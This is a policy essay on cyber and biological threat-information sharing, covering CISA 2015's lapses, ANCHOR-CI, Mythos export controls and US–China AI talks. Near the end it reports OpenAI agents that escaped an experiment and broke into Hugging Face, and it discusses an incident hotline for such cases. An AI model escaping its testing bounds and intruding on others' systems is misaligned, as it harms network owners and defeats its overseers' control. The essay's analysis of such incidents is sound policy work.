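*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February law applied retroactively from 30 September 2025. That helps companies that kept sharing information during the first lapse, but a cautious lawyer could not have counted on it in October 2025. Information that a company shared before a lapse stays protected whatever Congress does later.

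The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress adopted his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency CISA, which he believes threatened free speech through its disinformation work under President Biden. The Biden administration denied this. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the act, which has the same initials.

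Paul's concern about official pressure on companies is serious, but his amendment deals with social media posts, while the act deals with cyberattacks. The act already bars agencies from using it to force a company to hand over information or to make a federal contract depend on doing so. Congress could settle the two questions separately. President Trump's own cyber officials have asked for a straightforward renewal, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

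On 1 November, 35 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and associations for aviation and telecommunications, asked Congress to renew the act for ten years in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders have to share information faster and need legal certainty to do so. The House version of the bill includes the extension, which would run through 2035, but the Senate version does not.

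The act's protections end on 11 December unless Congress extends them. On 8 December, the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the act again (Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A long renewal is more likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension with no other changes.

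It is uncertain how much harm the lapses did. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned during the first lapse that companies might share less. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the market for some cybersecurity services could collapse without the act. Daniel has not seen "too much change", but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

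These views can be reconciled. Banks that have exchanged warnings for 25 years can rely on existing contracts and habits when the act lapses, and the longest lapse was six weeks. AI developers and small operators are just starting, and their lawyers have to decide whether to approve a new programme under an act that may expire within days. If the act's uncertain status is doing harm, it is probably by discouraging newcomers from joining, which is hard to detect from figures on existing members.

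### Meeting in private

Companies also need to discuss threats with officials, but American law generally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and publish their records. For years, operators could hold these discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose meetings the Department of Homeland Security exempted from the open-meeting rules. A power company could therefore tell officials about its weaknesses without making them public.

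The Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025 and introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did not fill the gap, because it keeps cyber threat indicators out of public records, and a frank conversation about how long a hospital could run without power does not clearly count as one.

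In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, says ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings quickly when a new threat appears. ANCHOR-CI also allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors, so an AI developer could join the information technology sector without waiting for AI to become its own sector. In the same article, Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than what it replaced.

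### Whether AI should be an official sector

ARI wants the President to go further and make AI the seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Hayden explains that this designation gives companies access to incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. The best argument for the designation is that software in many industries relies on models from a handful of developers, so one successful attack could spread to banks, hospitals and government offices at once.

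Hayden expects departments to fight over which agency leads. The Treasury and Commerce departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy, and every department would have to agree to CISA's leadership. He saw efforts to create a space sector run into the same problem. Kolasky points out that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function, so being designated a sector does not guarantee effective coordination.

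Neither man rejects the idea. Hayden believes official protection will one day cover at least frontier models, perhaps through an existing sector, and Kolasky expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to be designated eventually. They differ from ARI mainly over how soon a new sector could be useful.

Whether AI should have its own critical-infrastructure sector depends on what the sector is for. ARI's definition includes data centres and chip factories as well as developers. These are certainly targets, and Iranian drones have already attacked Amazon data centres. But chip makers don't know what criminals ask a model to do. For exchanging threat intelligence, adding the leading developers to the information technology sector through ANCHOR-CI would be quicker and might be enough. A separate sector makes more sense if the aim is to protect the whole supply chain. ARI also wants Congress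 to let the executive branch set minimum security standards for AI infrastructure, so some developers may see designation as a first step towards regulation.

### Trust that a law cannot supply

ARI's plan relies on CISA, which has less to offer than it used to. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA now issues fewer alerts, and that NIST adds context to only some newly recorded software flaws. He blames lower "staffing and dollars" for both. The White House has asked for deeper cuts to CISA.

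Better legal protection makes sharing information less risky for companies, but it can't make up for a lack of useful information in return. Companies want, for example, a warning about the next attack or a call from an analyst who has seen the same attackers elsewhere. If a developer sends CISA a server's address and hears nothing for a month, its security team will lose interest in sharing, even if its lawyers don't object.

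The government can also lose a company's trust in a dispute unrelated to threat intelligence. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was still on a federal blacklist in July, according to CPO Magazine's *New White House AI Platform to Foster Public-Private Coordination on Security Vulnerabilities*. Yet the NSA and CISA were reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. In March, a Washington Post article cited by ARI described Claude as central to the US campaign in Iran.

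The Pentagon reasonably objects to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software may support. But its blacklisting of the company is hard to defend as a security measure when the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, trusts the company's model to examine government systems. Other developers could easily conclude that the blacklisting was a punishment.

A developer also can't deal only with the agencies it trusts. The act requires Homeland Security to pass indicators it receives through its automated system to the other appropriate agencies, which include the Defense Department. If Anthropic reports an attacker to CISA this way, the Pentagon gets the report too. The act limits how the Pentagon may use the report and doesn't permit using it to win a contract dispute, but the company has to trust officials to respect that limit.

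The dispute has not ended Anthropic's cooperation with the government on testing models and vetting users. The effect on other companies is harder to judge. They also saw the government impose export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon's research. If news of a weak safeguard can lead to a model being taken off the market, a developer has good reason to fix the weakness before telling anyone.

### Users' conversations

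Sharing evidence of an attack can also expose users' private information. Much of a developer's evidence is what users typed, and the same account may contain questions about an illness, a divorce or an employer.

Privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the act. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent reviews by inspectors general found no case of personal information shared in violation of it. That finding is reassuring about addresses and file fingerprints, but it is weak evidence about conversations with AI models, because most indicators in the government's automated system come from government agencies.

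The duty to remove personal information would probably protect little of what these conversations contain, because it doesn't apply to anything directly related to the threat. In a conversation about breaking into a hospital, that could be nearly everything. Agencies may then use the material for purposes beyond cyber defence, including preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. A conversation that a company shared to stop a hacker could therefore become evidence in a different kind of case, even though each of these purposes is easy to justify on its own.

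Mistakes are also likely at this scale. Suppose a developer has 500 million users and, even after human review, wrongly reports one in a million of them. The government would hold suspicious-looking conversations from 500 innocent people, most of whom would never find out. The developer could avoid much of this harm by sharing addresses, links between accounts and a description of the attackers' methods, and handing over conversations only when a court orders it.

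That compromise is harder to apply in biology, because someone planning an attack may leave no hostile address or malicious file, only the conversation itself. The 2015 sharing act offers no legal protection here, so the developer would have to rely on ordinary privacy law, which lets communications companies disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A user who seems to be months away from ordering DNA may not count as an emergency, and it is unclear whether the law treats a chatbot conversation like an email.

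## Coordination between states

The criminals who tried to break into forty hospitals used a server abroad, and their next victims may be abroad too. A warning to those victims would have to cross a border, and the obstacles depend on which governments are involved. Close allies trust one another but classify much of what they know. Countries without leading AI developers depend on American companies and officials for access to the strongest models. The United States and China could each use shared information to attack the other.

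### What allies do together

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned business leaders that frontier models would change cyberattacks sooner than the industry expected. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) asks leaders to disconnect what doesn't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones, and rehearse for a breach. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) connects the warning to fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could quickly catch up with American AI.

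The forecast has held up well so far. The NCSC saw AI-enabled attacks rise from September, and the attacks mostly exploited the kinds of weakness on the list. But the agencies accepted that their advice was not new, and the statement contains no indicators or test results. The statement probably helped most where a security chief needed board approval for spending. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI, while American export controls barred citizens of the other four countries from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

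The guidance on disclosing software flaws that followed on 15 July is more practical. CISA and the NSA wrote it with a different group of partners, made up of the British and Dutch cyber agencies and JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for reported flaws. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign. The Dutch and the Japanese have coordinated disclosure for well over a decade, so experience may have mattered more than membership of an intelligence alliance. The guidance addresses, among other problems, the risk that suppliers will overlook or accidentally reveal a report that arrives through ordinary customer support, as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* explains.

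Anyone may read and forward the guidance. WaterISAC passed it to American water operators the next day in *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

In November 2024, ten founding members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched a network of AI security institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run the same tests on the same models and work out why their results differ. In an exercise published in July 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and Britain's AISI led tests of hacking ability.

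Common test methods are useful because institutes that test differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If one gives an agent 20 steps to break into a network and another gives it 100, their governments could disagree about the danger even though both institutes measured it correctly. But the network of institutes is not a warning system, and it has no power over releases. Membership doesn't entitle an institute to see an unreleased model, so each has to negotiate access with the developer. The British and American institutes cooperate most closely. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let both institutes test and help strengthen the companies' safeguards.

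### How classification slows a warning

Suppose the NSA finds in classified tests that a new model can take over a controller that European electricity companies use. It can tell its British counterpart fairly quickly, because the Five Eyes agencies have shared networks and procedures for secret material. Before the NSA can tell the Dutch, an American official has to approve releasing the information to them. The Dutch agency would then normally need American permission to pass it on, and the grid operator may employ nobody with the clearance to read it.

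Someone therefore has to write a version of the warning without the secret parts. The operator can still act on it if it leaves out how the agency learned of the threat. But if it also leaves out which controller is affected, all that remains is "patch your equipment", which the operator had already heard in June.

There are good reasons for each step, since disclosing an intercepted message can reveal who intercepted it. Agencies can still reduce the delay by first writing an unclassified version that names the affected product and the protective measures, and keeping the source in a separate document. Even with faster paperwork, if classification prevents allied institutes from seeing the American tests, they can't tell whether the threshold is too high.

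### Governments and banks without access

According to IEP Bocconi's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, complained that British banks did not have it. A government could therefore know how dangerous the model was while its banks could not use it to search their own code for weaknesses. By May, large American banks were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) said that the lack of access made the problem more serious for eurozone banks but was "not an excuse for inaction" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

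Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) describes an arrangement for Anthropic to explain the risks to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that Bailey chairs. The briefing could help regulators decide what to ask of banks, but no bank could learn from it which flaws were in its own systems.

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer Europe access. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, offered the European Commission access to a new model and began contacting member states. Anthropic had just declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

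Around the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make the agency the first EU body with access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements at the European end (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within 90 minutes (HSF Kramer's *License to model*, 2026).

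Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA was cut off. ENISA had probably never used the model, though. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

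When the US government partly relaxed the order in late June, it exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A German engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while an unlisted German bank could not. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

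The export order therefore explains only part of ENISA's wait. The order lasted 18 days, and ENISA's access was confirmed ten weeks after it ended. The rest of the delay presumably came from Anthropic's caution and the negotiations over terms. Either way, a European agency had to wait for decisions made in the United States.

Eurozone banks waited longer for access to Mythos. They were still excluded on 7 July, when the ECB gave them four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks, starting with systems exposed to the internet (Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026)). In November, after that deadline, the ECB was still warning that unequal access to advanced models put even well-defended banks at risk (EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026)).

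It is hard to say how much harm this did. When Glasswing members fix an operating system or a widely used library, banks in Frankfurt get the patch too. But the banks missed the chance to scan software that only they run with Mythos, and large banks have a lot of it. There is no public sign that attackers have broken into a eurozone bank through a flaw that Mythos would have found.

The political damage is easier to see. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted they could depend on American AI. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe needed the models but should also build its own capabilities and rely less on single companies and foreign countries (PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*). The ESRB, the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, also warned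 about depending on AI providers outside the EU. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) argues that the order undermined the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad.

The restrictions may also have improved safety less than Washington hoped. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that tighter controls won't fully stop valuable technology from spreading. Allies that are refused access can turn to open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

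It is not publicly known whether the US framework for testing models before release limits sharing with foreign governments. The order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" for early access, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one, and in October Conner still listed the question as open. The framework has not stopped all sharing. Officials finalised it by 3 August, but ENISA still had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and AISI later tested that model and its successor without their safeguards. It is less clear whether either body could have had the models before release, when testing is most useful. Because the US government can still impose export controls at short notice, a foreign agency that builds its defences around an American model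 needs a second model ready.

### The interest that the United States and China share

In May 2026, during President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). According to Quartz (2026), officials were planning in July to hold talks in September, and China wanted them to be technical rather than political.

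The first dialogue took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). According to China, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*). On 25 and 26 September, the governments announced another round for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, neither of which defines an incident.

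The case for cooperating against criminals and terrorists depends on four claims, and they are not equally convincing for both threats.

| Claim | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Such groups could use AI to do serious harm in either country | Criminals already attack with AI | Possible, but the evidence is uncertain |
| Neither government wants that harm | Doubtful when only the other country suffers | Very likely, since a disease can spread to both |
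| Neither can prevent it alone | Both countries produce capable models | Both also have companies that make DNA |
| They can exchange something that helps against these groups more than it helps the rival | True of some information, false of unpatched flaws | True of some information, false of weapon designs |

State-sponsored hacking is the main reason to doubt the second claim. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude, and American agencies also spy through computer networks. State and criminal hackers can also be hard to tell apart. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon with hacking both on behalf of China's security agencies and on their own initiative, to sell those agencies what they stole. If the US warned China about a group like that, the warning might go to a government that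 buys what the group steals.

A government that employs hackers can still fear attacks by others. In November 2023, ransomware criminals hit the American arm of ICBC, a Chinese state-owned bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. The attack harmed both China and the United States. The two countries probably share an interest in stopping large-scale extortion and sabotage, but much less interest in stopping the theft of secrets.

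The dispute over distillation bears on the third claim. On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale". They named six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In July, Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation that amounted to theft (Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026)). Reuters later reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that month. American policy may have encouraged distillation. Asia Times reports that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek turned to it, because it is far cheaper than building a model from scratch, as Washington tightened chip controls.

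Much of this dispute is commercial. But Meserole argues that distillation passes on a model's hacking skills without its safeguards. If so, and the copy becomes an open-weight model, criminals in both countries can use it. American restrictions on American models can't prevent that, so although the accusation makes talks harder, it also gives both countries more reason to hold them.

The accusation did not stop the September agreement, which came 17 days later, but it could still limit what experts say to each other. An American developer detects distillation partly by spotting groups of linked accounts that behave oddly, and it uses similar methods to catch criminals. It won't want to explain those methods to a delegation from a country whose companies it suspects of evading them.

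In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practice instead of an arms-control agreement. The two countries would discuss cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not export controls, policy on open models or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled without the right mix.

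Talks are easier to start if they leave out the most contentious subjects. But open models are the most likely way for a criminal to get a powerful system that nobody can withdraw, so talks about criminals would miss much of the problem if they excluded these models. The two sides could compare how developers test a model for dangerous biological capabilities before publishing its weights, without negotiating over whether to publish them.

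### What rivals could safely exchange

Reports of unpatched flaws are poor candidates for sharing between rival states, because the recipient can use them to attack systems until operators install the fix. Suppose an American agency tells the Chinese government about a flaw today, the maintainer releases a patch in 30 days, and most operators have installed it 90 days from now. Chinese hackers would have three months to use the flaw. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. US agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for their own operations. Neither government could convincingly promise to use a report only for defence.

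Whether a government should share a warning with another state depends heavily on the type of information, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a warning prevents 10 units of damage to the sender by helping the other country's police or companies stop criminals who threaten both countries. If the warning describes an unpatched flaw, and there is a one-in-five chance that the other state exploits it and does 80 units of damage, the expected damage is 16 and the sender should not share it with that state. If it describes a criminal's server, the chance of comparable damage might be one in a hundred, so the expected damage is 0.8 and sharing is worthwhile. A government can apply the same reasoning to each item. Flaws should go straight to the maintainer, in whichever country that is, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure.

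Incident notices look more promising. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could as easily have entered a Chinese hospital's network, and Beijing might have taken this for an American attack. A quick message that the agents had escaped from an experiment, with the addresses and times involved, could prevent retaliation and help the hospital remove them, while revealing little about how the model works. But a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the notice would need details the recipient can check against its own records.

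ChinaTechNews compares the new channel to a nuclear hotline. The purpose is similar, but a government that knows whether it has launched a missile may not know what a private company's agents have done. After its monitoring alert in June, OpenAI took more than three weeks to publicly identify the escaped agents as its own. For most of that time, US officials would have had nothing to say over a hotline unless someone in Washington could get answers from the company.

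It isn't obvious who would handle the channel on each side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority can't evaluate the models. In the United States, at least nine agencies and offices have some part in the work, and none is clearly responsible for talks with China on reducing risk. The channel would need a named office on each side, available at night and able to reach developers directly.

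Safety practice is the easiest information for states to exchange, because much of it is already public. Experts could compare ways to isolate an AI agent during testing, or to tell a biologist's legitimate question from a dangerous one. They should not share the exact prompts and thresholds, which would help someone evade the safeguards.

Warnings about non-state groups could save the most lives but need the tightest limits. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and one could ask another for help against dissidents. A warning can also reveal how an agency was watching a group. Both problems are smaller if the two sides exchange only warnings about defined acts, such as an attempt to buy DNA from a dangerous virus or to disable a power grid, and leave out the group's politics.

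### What the biological treaties can do

States already have a common rule on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a toxin designed with AI. Nearly 190 countries have joined, including the United States and China, and each must also prevent the development and production of such agents and toxins on its own territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every UN member to keep these weapons from non-state groups.

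The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade records or publications, but someone would still need the right to enter a laboratory to confirm them.

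Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can do more about the groups that worry the United States and China. They could agree that each country's duty to prevent biological weapons work within its borders includes screening DNA orders and testing AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. The agreement wouldn't bind companies directly, but it would give governments without screening rules a reason to write some and a template to follow.

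Under the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify the WHO if the outbreak could become an international emergency. The rules apply whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate, so a government doesn't have to prove an attack before reporting an outbreak. The WHO can then share information and advise on treatment, but it can send experts only if the country agrees. It is not responsible for finding the culprit. The UN Secretary-General can order a separate investigation into an alleged attack.

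The United States left the WHO in January 2026. American health agencies can still exchange data with other countries one at a time, but this is slower and less reliable when an outbreak reaches dozens of countries. The withdrawal also removed a forum where American and Chinese officials used to meet.

Neither the convention nor the WHO provides a way to pass on a warning before anyone is ill. If an American DNA maker refuses a customer whose laboratory doesn't exist, that customer can order from a company in China, and no treaty body is responsible for alerting the Chinese company. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has members in both countries and might pass on such warnings if privacy law allowed it. Scientists from the two countries have worked together before. In 2021, scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins helped write common guidelines for biologists' conduct.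 Sharing warnings about fake laboratories would be a good first thing for the new dialogue to try, because it would reveal nothing about either country's AI models or unpatched software.
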